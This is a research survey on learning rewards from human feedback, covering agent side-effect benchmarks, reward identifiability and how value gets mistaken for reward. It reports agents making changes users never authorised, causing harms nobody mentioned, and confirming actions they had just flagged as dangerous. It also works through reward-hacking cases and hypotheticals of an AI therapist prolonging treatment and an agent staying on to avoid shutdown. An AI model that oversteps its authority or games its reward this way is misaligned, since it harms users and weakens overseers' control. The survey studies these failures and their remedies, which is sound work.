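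They tested this in six simulated environments, with goals such as reaching a target and safety rules such as staying out of certain areas. The table gives averages, scaled so that an agent trained with the true safety rule gets a task reward of 1 and an agent that ignores safety has a safety cost of 1.

| What the agent learned from | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
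| Task reward plus a reward model, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined policies, two versions | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Task reward plus comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Agents can therefore learn a safety rule from ordinary preferences, though they perform modestly worse than agents trained with separate questions about safety. However, a program, rather than people, calculated every answer from known rewards that all included the same safety rule, and some of the recorded behaviour came from agents already trained to obey it. When Lin and Brown flipped some answers at random, the agents became less safe. The experiments also don't show whether an agent would avoid a danger that had never come up in the comparisons.

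### Predicting what people permit

Language models are a better test of the argument about free concepts, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people mind. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten of them on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. In one, the user asks for generated files in a downloads folder to be cleaned up. Moving a file to the trash is reasonable, but deleting it permanently is riskier. The models could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three students labelled the same scenarios.

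The models clearly had some relevant concepts. They chose to go ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often when an action became irreversible, although some of these scenarios also changed in other ways. Their answers matched the students' majority label 51% to 73% of the time, while each student agreed with the other two in 74% to 80% of scenarios. But a crude keyword rule that Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios scored 69%, higher than eight of the models, so agreement alone is weak evidence of understanding.

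General concepts also don't determine what a particular person will allow. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked fifteen people to act as shoppers and decide whether an agent should buy an item automatically, check first or not buy it. They disagreed a great deal, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple statistical model trained on one person's labels predicted which other purchases that person would allow with 86% accuracy for clothes and 81% for hotels. The best of 80 combinations of language model and prompt, chosen separately for each person, reached 74% and 64%. For most people, 30 to 40 labels were enough to make useful predictions.

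Language models seem to be worse at spotting side effects in records of what an agent did. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), ten models reviewed long computer tasks, and each correctly labelled between 0% and 24% of the 232 bad side effects. They may have detected some of the others but labelled them as a different kind of mistake. This is a problem for developers who replace human judgements with cheaper AI ones, because feedback that misses side effects can't train a model to avoid them.

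### Unrequested changes in office work

The most direct evidence on everyday side effects comes from SABENCH, a set of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks introduced in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026). Each task has a list of the changes the user authorised, specifying the tool, action, item and fields. A program counts any other change the agent makes as unauthorised. The only general exception is that an agent may mark an email as read if it also does something else with that email, such as replying. The list is empty for ambiguous requests, so the agent has to ask before changing anything.

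In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, which also has an open ticket in the system. The user has authorised only the reply. Four of the eleven models tested also added a comment to the ticket.

Across 2,211 runs, the models met the user's goal in 89.2% and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Competence doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met about 88% of goals, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. On ambiguous requests, models changed something without asking 38.8% of the time, even though their instructions told them to ask. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overall rate on a different set of tasks, with agents exceeding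 their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Giving those agents more time to reason made almost no difference.

Of the SABENCH runs counted as meeting the goal, 12.8% (252 runs) included an unauthorised change. Of those 252 runs, 192 were on ambiguous tasks, which have no goal conditions and count as successful whatever the agent does. When the request was clear and the agent fulfilled it, only 60 of 1,477 runs (4.1%) included an unauthorised change.

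The 4.1% figure gives fairly good support to the argument about free concepts. The models' instructions included no penalty for side effects, yet the models usually left other things alone when they knew what the user wanted. An agent that did a hundred such tasks a week would still make unauthorised changes in about four of them. Some of these changes might not bother anyone. Three volunteers reviewed 106 changes from the benchmark. They reached no clear majority on 28, and their majority view agreed with the list on 72 of the other 78.

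The researchers also tried two additional instructions on 115 of the harder tasks. One was for the agent to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing an item the user hadn't named. The other was to list all its intended changes before making any.

| Model | Unauthorised changes: original / ask first / list first | Goals met: original / ask first / list first |
|---|---|---|
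| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% / 5.2% / 13.0% | 95.7% / 79.1% / 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% / 12.2% / 20.0% | 93.9% / 80.0% / 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% / 7.0% / 13.0% | 97.4% / 84.3% / 95.7% |

Asking first is a hand-designed solution, close to the locked default for household robots. It cut the number of runs with unauthorised changes by more than half, without any new human feedback. The effect of listing changes first was statistically clear only for Qwen. Asking first also lowered the number of goals met, but probably by more than it would in real use, because nobody in the test answered the agents' questions. In a separate experiment, Pochampally replied "yes" to simple requests for permission, and the models then acted in 117 of 120 cases.

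### Harm that nobody mentioned

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, looked for dangers that a coding agent would have to notice for itself. They had an AI model slightly reword ordinary programming tasks, leaving something vague or giving the agent more freedom, and write a hidden test for a particular kind of harm in each. They kept a task only if another agent completed it and caused the harm, then chose the 150 that AI judges rated highest.

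In one task, the agent had to write a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. The agent emptied the first file after copying it, so later runs had nothing to add. The script met the requirement but left the user's original file empty.

Four newer and stronger agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 44.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, with 26.7%. These rates don't reflect everyday use, because Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which weaker agents had caused harm. Some tasks were also flawed, and human reviewers accepted only 84% of a sample of 25. If 16% of all tasks are invalid and the agents completed every invalid task harmfully, harmful completions of valid tasks would still make up about 42% of cases.

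This is evidence against relying on training to cover unlisted dangers. A penalty on changes to files would have applied to the emptied file even if nobody had anticipated that script. But it would miss other harms, because the harmful change can be exactly the one the user requested.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested harms of this second kind. For example, a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page says the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another says Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming on its own. Six general-purpose models from Chinese developers made harmful bookings of this sort in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%.

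Some models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 caused none of these harms and completed 78% of matching tasks that were safe. GPT-6.1 Sol, at its lowest reasoning setting, caused 3.6% of the harms and completed 84% of the safe tasks. The Chinese models completed at least 92% of the safe tasks. Training can therefore produce a model that usually avoids dangers nobody has pointed out to it, though so far such models have been somewhat less useful.

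### Recognising harm and acting on it

*AgentAbstain* (2026) distinguishes two reasons an agent might go ahead when it should stop. In an awareness failure, it doesn't recognise the constraint. In a compliance failure, it recognises the constraint but goes ahead anyway. The argument about free concepts mainly addresses awareness failures.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the same reasoning models could both recognize harm and avoid causing it. When shown the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed, the models answered "stop" in 90% to 97% of harmful cases and 9% to 15% of safe ones. When they acted as agents, they caused 18% to 51% of the harms, and they had answered "stop" to more than four-fifths of those. Some noted the danger of a booking in their reasoning and then confirmed it.

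The other experiments found similar gaps. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user in 47.5% of Pochampally's scenarios when judging a proposed action, but in only 4.2% when doing the task with tools. In Shimizu and colleagues' shopping test, models had already reported missing or conflicting evidence before 60% of the purchases they made on weak evidence. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found that information about safety was still present inside models when they preferred a forbidden action. Altering the parts involved in safety judgements only weakly affected which action the models preferred.

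Agents also often fail to recognise a risk. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), unsafe behaviour most often began this way, with the agent carrying out the request. More examples of harm might help such agents. But a model that already gives the right answer when asked about a risk needs training that changes its actions, such as human feedback on them or a penalty for side effects. Pretraining may therefore reduce the feedback needed to teach an agent about a danger, but not the feedback needed to make the agent avoid it.

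### Why these results can't isolate human feedback

The language models in these tests learned from huge amounts of human writing. Leading developers then train their models using a combination of human comparisons, AI judgements and written rules. Claude Opus 5.5's caution in the spa test could have come from any of these sources, including Anthropic's constitution documents, so we can't credit it to human feedback alone.

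The failures are equally hard to interpret. If later reinforcement learning rewarded models for finishing tasks and ignored side effects, it could have weakened caution they had learned from people. The nearly fivefold difference between the best and worst models on SABENCH doesn't show what caused the failures, because the models differ in size, data and training methods.

Lin and Brown controlled the training much more closely, and the reward for their simulated robots included no hand-written safety rule. But the robots had never been trained on human writing, so the experiment couldn't test whether broad training gives a model the idea of harm before anyone provides feedback.

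## Why can the same feedback fit both an objective and a strategy?

A robot that never breaks anything can still pursue the wrong goal if it mistakes a person's strategy for their objective. Krakovna and Leike disagreed most about whether human feedback can separate the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice fits two explanations, because she may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

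Alice could pick vegetables from the same menu a thousand times, and both explanations would still fit, because they predict the same choices. Her reward function is therefore not identifiable from this kind of data, however much of it the assistant collects. In the house with 20 features, by contrast, the robot only needed enough answers.

### Different rewards with the same best behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell start from a person's optimal behaviour and work out every reward function that would make it optimal. There are always many. For example, doubling every reward leaves the same behaviour optimal.

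Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already described a less obvious family, whose members differ by the same term that can mislead a learner with the wrong discount rate:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

The number Φ is the state's potential. When the discount rate γ is right, adding this term to the reward for each step never changes which policies are best. To prove this, follow any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra reward:

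[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and only the first potential remains. Every policy that starts from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the choice of the best.

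Suppose Φ is 10 while the robot holds the cup and 0 otherwise, and later rewards count in full. The robot gains 10 points when it picks up the cup and loses 10 when it drops or delivers it, so each delivery trip has the same total as before. A plain bonus of 10 points for picking up the cup has no matching deduction, so the robot could repeatedly pick up the cup and put it down, gaining 8 points every two steps after step costs, and never deliver it.

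Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures to bonuses that lack this form. In a 1998 experiment that Marklund and colleagues recount, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its goal learned to circle the goal without ever reaching it. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that apart from rescaling the reward, any other change of this kind can make the wrong policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

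*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a potential can reward an agent for going round in a loop, contrary to a common belief. If Φ is −100 and γ is 0.99, the agent gets 1 extra point for each step it stands still. Those points total 100 after discounting, but every other policy from the same state also gets 100 extra points, so they give the agent no reason to prefer standing still.

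### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a test for whether ambiguity is harmful. If all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use, it doesn't matter which one the system learns. For example, Alice's reason for picking vegetables doesn't matter if an assistant only ever chooses between vegetables and ordinary ice cream, but it does matter once the menu includes a healthy ice cream.

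They also worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined, assuming unlimited data and a learner with the right model of how people respond. The table omits events that can't happen or that the agent can never reach.

| Data | Reward functions that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | All those with the same best actions |
| Behaviour in which better actions are more likely | Those that differ by a potential, or in how they divide reward among an action's chance outcomes |
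| Comparisons of whole trips, with some random error | Those that differ by a potential with the same value at every starting state |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with some random error | Only the true one |

The random error helps because it shows how strongly people prefer one clip to another. If they always picked the better clip, their answers would reveal only the order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 points and a risky one is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the win were worth only 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. But in both cases people would rank winning first, the safe result second and losing last.

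The table's last row seems to favour Leike's side, but only if people judge a clip solely by the reward inside it. Under that assumption, comparing short clips would be enough to identify the reward exactly. If people also think about what happens next, the learner has the wrong model of their judgments and the guarantee no longer applies.

Ambiguity can also become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a lift comes half the time when the robot presses the button, and the true reward is 10 if it comes and 0 if it doesn't. A person's decision to press the button depends only on the average, which is 5. A learned reward of 1,005 if the lift comes and −995 if it doesn't has the same average, so it fits the person's behaviour equally well. In a building where the lift comes 60% of the time, the true average is 6, but the learned one is 205. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward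 of this type can be wrong by any amount wherever the odds have changed. The proof requires a reward that depends on an action's outcome as well as on the action and the state in which the agent takes it. Potentials don't cause this problem, because their terms cancel regardless of what the actions lead to.

### Separating goals from mistakes

These results assume that the learner knows how a person's goals lead to their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. The learner sees only the behaviour. If the robot's owner always walks round the vase, at least four combinations fit:

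| What the owner wants | How the owner plans |
|---|---|
| An intact vase | Chooses well |
| A broken vase | Always chooses the worst action for that goal |
| Nothing | Behaves this way whatever the goal |
| To take exactly these steps, each for its own sake | Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward |

The last combination treats every strategy as an objective. Watching the owner for longer can't rule it out, because all four combinations fit even if the learner knows what the owner would do in every situation. Every possible reward function fits the behaviour when paired with some planner. An agent with no further information could therefore do very badly. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

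Learners often avoid such problems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. The third and fourth combinations are close to the simplest possible, because each adds very little to a description of the behaviour itself. The second is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses both the goal and the planner.

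They also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation would be much longer because it would need exact details of human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such differences. The formal results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is very short.

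Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers have to build in assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. This also applies to human feedback, because answering a comparison is a form of behaviour. The Bradley–Terry formula contains one such assumption, that people usually pick the clip with the higher reward. The result supports Krakovna's general view that learning needs help from designers, but an impact penalty wouldn't provide this help, because it discourages the robot from breaking the vase but doesn't help it learn why the owner avoids breaking it.

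A fairly weak assumption may be enough in simple cases. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah described an experiment in which he and three colleagues trained a neural network to infer simulated people's goals and biases together. With no extra assumptions, the learned rewards were so arbitrary that optimising them earned about zero true reward on average. The researchers then trained the network to plan optimally before showing it any human behaviour, so that it began by assuming that people plan well. Shah said this worked reasonably well.

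### Judging a clip by where it ends

A learner can also go wrong when people make no mistakes, if it misreads what their answers mean. The standard method ignores whatever follows a clip, but Marklund and colleagues use a model in which people judge a clip by

reward so far + value of the state where it ends

and the difference between two clips' scores determines the probability of choosing each, through the same logistic function as before. This would explain why the owner preferred the gripper clip to the one of the robot facing a wall.

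Their Theorem 2 shows what the standard method learns from such people. Suppose two one-step clips start in the same state, and one ends in state a and the other in state b. The reward for the starting state is the same in both, so the person's choice depends on V(a) − V(b), the difference in value. The standard method assumes that it depends on r̂(a) − r̂(b), the difference in learned reward. With unlimited data, the method matches people's choices exactly, which requires

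r̂(a) − r̂(b) = V(a) − V(b)

If a chain of such comparisons links all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, so the method treats every means as an end, in proportion to its usefulness. The theorem applies to reward models that score states, and to clips one step long. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value.

They call such a mixture conflation. A learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V if

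c × r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some positive c, some k, and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k only rescale the learned reward, while β measures the degree of conflation. Theorem 2 describes the extreme case, in which β is 1.

### The robot that never lets go

Marklund and colleagues show how harmful this can be in an example with three states. We can picture it as a robot that waits for orders, picks up a cup when an order arrives, and delivers the cup. Waiting earns 0 points per step, holding the cup earns −1, and delivering it earns M. At each step where the waiting robot chooses to move on, an order arrives with probability ε. Once it has the cup, it can deliver it at the next step or keep holding it. After a delivery, it must return to waiting.

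Let M be 100 and ε be 1/98. An order takes 98 steps to arrive on average, so a full cycle takes 100 steps and earns 99 points. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 points for each step of holding the cup, a twentieth of the reward for delivering it.

| What the robot does | True average per step | Average under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers every cup | 0.99 | 1.05 |
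| Waits forever | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the first cup forever | −1 | 5 |

A robot that maximises the learned reward never delivers anything and gets the worst possible true score. Delivering a cup would earn 100 points immediately, but the robot would then have to wait a long time before it could hold another.

Very little conflation is enough to cause this. The robot runs forever, so Marklund and colleagues define the value of a state as the total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average. Holding the cup has a value 97.02 higher than waiting, and delivering it has a value 99.01 higher than waiting. A learned reward with a β of about 0.06 therefore gives 5 points for holding. In this example, the robot stops delivering once β exceeds about 0.02.

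Theorem 1 states that in this three-state world, for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the learned reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the longer version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues prove this for ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². These conditions are stricter than necessary. When β is 0.06, they require M to be above 2,500, but the robot in the example already fails when M is 100.

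Theorem 3 combines the first two results. If the robot learns from comparisons that meet the conditions of Theorem 2, the same failure occurs for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

which is only about 1.01 in this example. The owner's answers would even favour the right action. When comparing a robot that delivers the cup with one that keeps holding it, the owner would choose the delivery 88% of the time. But the learned reward would pay about 97 points for every step of holding, while delivering every cup would average only about 2 points per step.

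Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable. The agent can rarely return to high-reward states, and it can easily stay in or return to other states that have high value but a reward well below average. The first feature matters a lot here, because the robot would keep delivering cups despite the 5-point error if orders arrived after fewer than 19 steps on average.

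Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a short time, perhaps a minute, and then builds up to longer periods. A therapist that had learned to value these short successes could keep the patient repeating them, because a cured patient would no longer need therapy. Similarly, an agent whose owner wants it to shut down might earn reward for steps towards shutting down and stay on to collect more.

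These examples are suggestive, but Theorems 1 and 3 cover only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem for future work. They also say their definition is probably too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect people's anticipation of future rewards to influence the learned reward heavily. The theorems also assume an agent that fully optimises the learned reward, but the KL penalty might stop a real agent before it reached the worst policy.

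### When people judge the decision

Including value in a learned reward does no harm if something subtracts it again. Knox and colleagues suggested in their 2022 paper that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much worse the agent did than it could have done from the same starting point. When no chance is involved,

−regret = reward so far + value of the final state − value of the first state

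The last term makes a big difference. Suppose a delivery is worth 50 points and each step subtracts 1, as in the original cup example. In clip A, the robot is two steps from delivering the cup and stands still for one step. In clip B, the robot is ten steps from delivering the cup and moves one step closer.

| How the person judges | Score for A | Score for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
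| Reward in the clip | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| Reward plus final value | 47 | 40 | 99.9% |
| Regret | −1 | 0 | 27% |

Someone who judges by final value picks the robot closer to success, while someone who judges by regret picks the one that is making progress. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the first state's value cancels out when both clips start in the same state, so the two approaches agree. If both clips also run until the task ends, the final value is zero and all three approaches agree. This supports Leike's idea that people should judge only outcomes.

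To compare the regret model with the standard one, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips from a simple delivery game. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and the penalty for driving varied by road. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the standard model did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that better matched people's interests.

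They also prove that unlimited preferences based on regret identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The standard model can't always do this. For example, adding 2 points to every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it turns the robot's loss of 1 point per step into a gain of 1 point, so the robot would do best by never finishing. The regret model avoids this problem. However, having the same best policies in one environment doesn't show which things people want for their own sake, so Alice's assistant could still choose badly when the menu changes.

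*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but developers use the standard method. When the reward model can score actions as well as states, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. This is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other, by the amount of long-run reward that the action loses. Adding a potential equal to each state's value to the true reward gives the same result, so if the model learns the optimal advantage exactly, the best policies stay the same. The robot with the cup would then gain nothing by holding on to it, because each step would add the value of holding the cup and subtract it again.

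In practice, the model learns the advantage with some error, and small errors can add up. If the best action scores 0.1 instead of 0 in every state, the robot can collect points forever by walking in a circle. If it scores −0.1, the robot has a reason to end the task early. Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small gridworlds with artificial preferences. They compared agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, the highest total score available from any loop predicted which agent would do better. They concluded that the mistake usually does little harm, but warned that it often gives agents an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

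They also suggest a reason why learning from comparisons has worked so well for language models. Training for the models they discuss, including early versions of ChatGPT, treats each reply as a separate task, so it doesn't add up scores over a conversation. If people judge replies by regret, this is the right way to use their judgements, because the best reply is the one with the highest advantage. The risk returns if developers add up the scores over many turns. For instance, if a clarifying question always earned a small positive score, an assistant could score higher by asking more questions than by finishing the task.

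## Can richer feedback separate objectives from strategies?

The standard method treats strategies as objectives because it explains a person's choice only by the reward inside the clip. Several researchers have tried to give the learner a second possible explanation, or to collect choices that the two explanations predict differently. Others leave the learned reward unchanged and limit how far ahead the agent looks when maximising it. Each remedy works under certain conditions, and the hardest to meet is that people can tell what the agent has really done.

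### Learning expectations along with rewards

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) introduced the model of choice behind the conflation theorems. In this model, people judge a clip by both the reward within it and the future reward they expect after it ends. The paper's method accounts for this by jointly fitting a reward function r and a value function V to the choices, where V represents the person's expectations.

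Clips that end in the same state show how this can work. Suppose two clips each last ten steps and end with the robot beside its owner, holding the cup. In clip A, the robot picks up the cup at the start and carries it all the way. In clip B, it arrives empty-handed and takes the cup from a nearby table at the last moment. The owner expects the same future after both clips, so V cancels out, and any preference must come from r. If gripping the cup were worth 5 points per step, the owner would almost always choose A. If the owner chooses each clip about half the time, gripping has no reward of its own.

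The method assumes that some reward function captures the person's preferences about the long-run future, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under these assumptions, some pair of r and V fits the person's choices, and that for every pair that fits, ranking futures by r gives the same order as the person's preferences.

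The person's expectations can be wrong. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure at the right of a grid and mistakenly thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. They will prefer clips in which the robot heads left. A learner that assumes people judge by regret and know how the grid works will infer a large reward at the left edge. The model with a separate V can attribute the preference to a false belief and still learn that only the treasure matters.

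Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who had the same goal. Only one of them believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The program recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, for rewards between 0 and 1. Larger expected future rewards slowed learning, and using only pairs of clips that ended in the same state sped it up.

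Giving that much feedback on just 25 squares would take a person 13 to 21 hours at three to five seconds per comparison, the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors. An error of 0.1 could also be too large. In the earlier example of the robot that never lets go, the robot stops delivering cups if the learned reward for holding one is too high by just 2% of the reward range.

The theorem also assumes that the person expects nothing in a clip to permanently change the future. This limit matters for side effects because someone who expects a broken vase to stay broken doesn't fit the assumption. The method can also fail if people judge by regret and have false beliefs, because it then can't separate the two.

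### Changing what the means leads to

Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream for her health or because she likes the taste. Her choice doesn't show which, because vegetables always come with the health benefits. Suppose she can now get the same benefits from a pill. If she eats vegetables for her health, she can take the pill and have the ice cream, but if she likes the taste, she will keep eating vegetables.

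Her choices can even show how much each reason matters. Let t be how much more she likes the taste of vegetables than ice cream (negative if she prefers ice cream), and let h be how much she values the health benefits. Under the logistic formula, the difference in score is t + h without the pill and t with it. If she picks vegetables 88% of the time without the pill, t + h is 2. If that drops to 27% with the pill, t is −1, so h is 3. This works only if Alice knows about the pill and trusts it. If she doubts that it works, she will keep eating vegetables, and the assistant will wrongly conclude that she loves them.

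Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version for learners that watch people act. They assume that the person chooses better actions more often, according to a formula the learner knows. Watching the person in a single environment doesn't narrow down the value of any state, because for any set of values, exactly one reward function explains the behaviour. With 100 states, the learner has 100 numbers it can't determine.

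Suppose the learner also sees someone with the same reward function act in a second environment. If there are four actions, it has 400 equations for 200 unknown values, 100 in each environment. When the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to a constant. Watching two people with different discount rates in the same environment can also be enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the method fails if adding one potential in the first environment and another in the second turns the true reward into the same false one.

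Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a program can check by calculating the rank of a matrix. They also found a case in which no number of environments is enough. If something like the weather changes independently of everything else, including people's actions, a reward function that adds 10 points for every rainy day explains their behaviour as well as the true one. The extra points are harmless as long as the agent using that reward function can't affect the weather, but could lead it to cause rain if it finds a way.

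Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is easier to identify if designers restrict it to a weighted sum of a few chosen features, another case in which a prior reduces the data needed. But the learner also has to know how each environment works and how much each person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate's results on slightly wrong discount rates suggest that approximate knowledge may not be enough, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in how an environment is described can mislead their rank test.

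A learner that can design its own environments needs few of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a knockout tournament. They pair up the states and let the person stay in one or move to the other, repeating this until they find the best and worst states. For each remaining state, they offer a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent shows where the state lies between the two extremes. With 1,000 states and an allowed error of 1%, this takes about 27 environments, although the learner has to observe what the person would do in every state of each one.

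Nobody can rearrange a household so freely, so Amin and Singh also studied a maze in which the experimenter can only add or remove walls. Suppose an animal takes the shortest route to x, which passes through y. It may want to visit y, or y may just be on the way. The experimenter can find out which by moving the walls so that the shortest route to x no longer passes through y. In simulations with rewards of up to 10, the best method that used a single maze still had errors above 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible was effective.

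In ordinary use, the tasks come from the owner's life. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who brings lasting goals to every task, such as staying healthy and solvent, as well as the task's own goal. The agent proposes a plan for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the plan is clearly worse than what they would have done. The number of corrections is limited even if the tasks arrive in the worst possible order. With 20 features, each correction reduces the volume of the region the agent is searching for the right weights by at least 2.3%.

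Alice's assistant could watch her for years without learning why she eats vegetables, but the reason matters only when her options change. The assistant may then make a bad suggestion, and it will learn something new from her correction. But Alice has to recognise that the suggestion is bad, preferably before the assistant acts on it.

### Asking about cases that haven't happened

Alice doesn't need a real pill if the assistant can ask what she would do with an imaginary one. Siddharth Reddy, Jan Leike and three colleagues described a method of this kind in 2019. Their program learns to predict how its environment responds to actions and uses the predictions to generate clips. It looks for clips that the reward model scores very high or very low, clips whose scores are uncertain, and clips unlike those already used. A person labels the clips, and the program refits the reward model.

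For the robot that never lets go, the highest-scoring clip would show it holding a cup indefinitely. The owner could reject this behavior before any robot tried it. In tests on a navigation task and a car-racing game, the method's reward models worked better from new starting positions than those of earlier methods, and the method corrected reward hacking before deployment. However, the tests used simulated people. The program also has to generate the case that matters, and a program that has only seen vegetables and ice cream is unlikely to generate a pill.

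Asking people for their reasons might be easier still. If Alice said "I eat them for my health," she would settle a question that many choices from the same menu leave open, and a language model can understand her answer. But people don't always know their reasons. Few of the buyers in the chocolate experiment would have mentioned their social security numbers. Alice's answer also doesn't reveal whether she wants health for its own sake or to stay active for her grandchildren. Reasons are useful evidence, but a learner should still compare them with what people choose.

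### Limiting how far ahead the agent optimises

Marklund and colleagues warn that perfectly separating ends from means may be too difficult. Another remedy is to accept the conflated reward and shorten the agent's horizon. The table shows how this works in the worst case, where the robot learns the value of each state as if it were reward.

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an order | 0 | 0 |
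| Holding the cup | −1 | 97.02 |
| Delivering the cup | 100 | 99.01 |

A robot that maximises its long-run average never lets go of the cup, as before. A robot that considers only its next step compares 97.02 for holding with 99.01 for delivering, so it delivers. While waiting, it moves on because that offers a small chance of 97.02 points instead of a certain 0. This robot follows the best policy without any planning, because the learned reward already accounts for the future.

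With the true reward, the one-step robot would never pick up a cup, because the reward subtracts a point for holding one. It would pick one up only if the reward contained the same error that makes the long-run robot fail. More generally, if the true reward depends only on the state, an agent that always moves to the state with the highest expected value follows the best policy.

Google DeepMind researchers developed a training method based on a similar idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent's score for each step is

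score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the step with rewards that arrive later, but MONA doesn't. The researchers prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the state and rewards of its present step.

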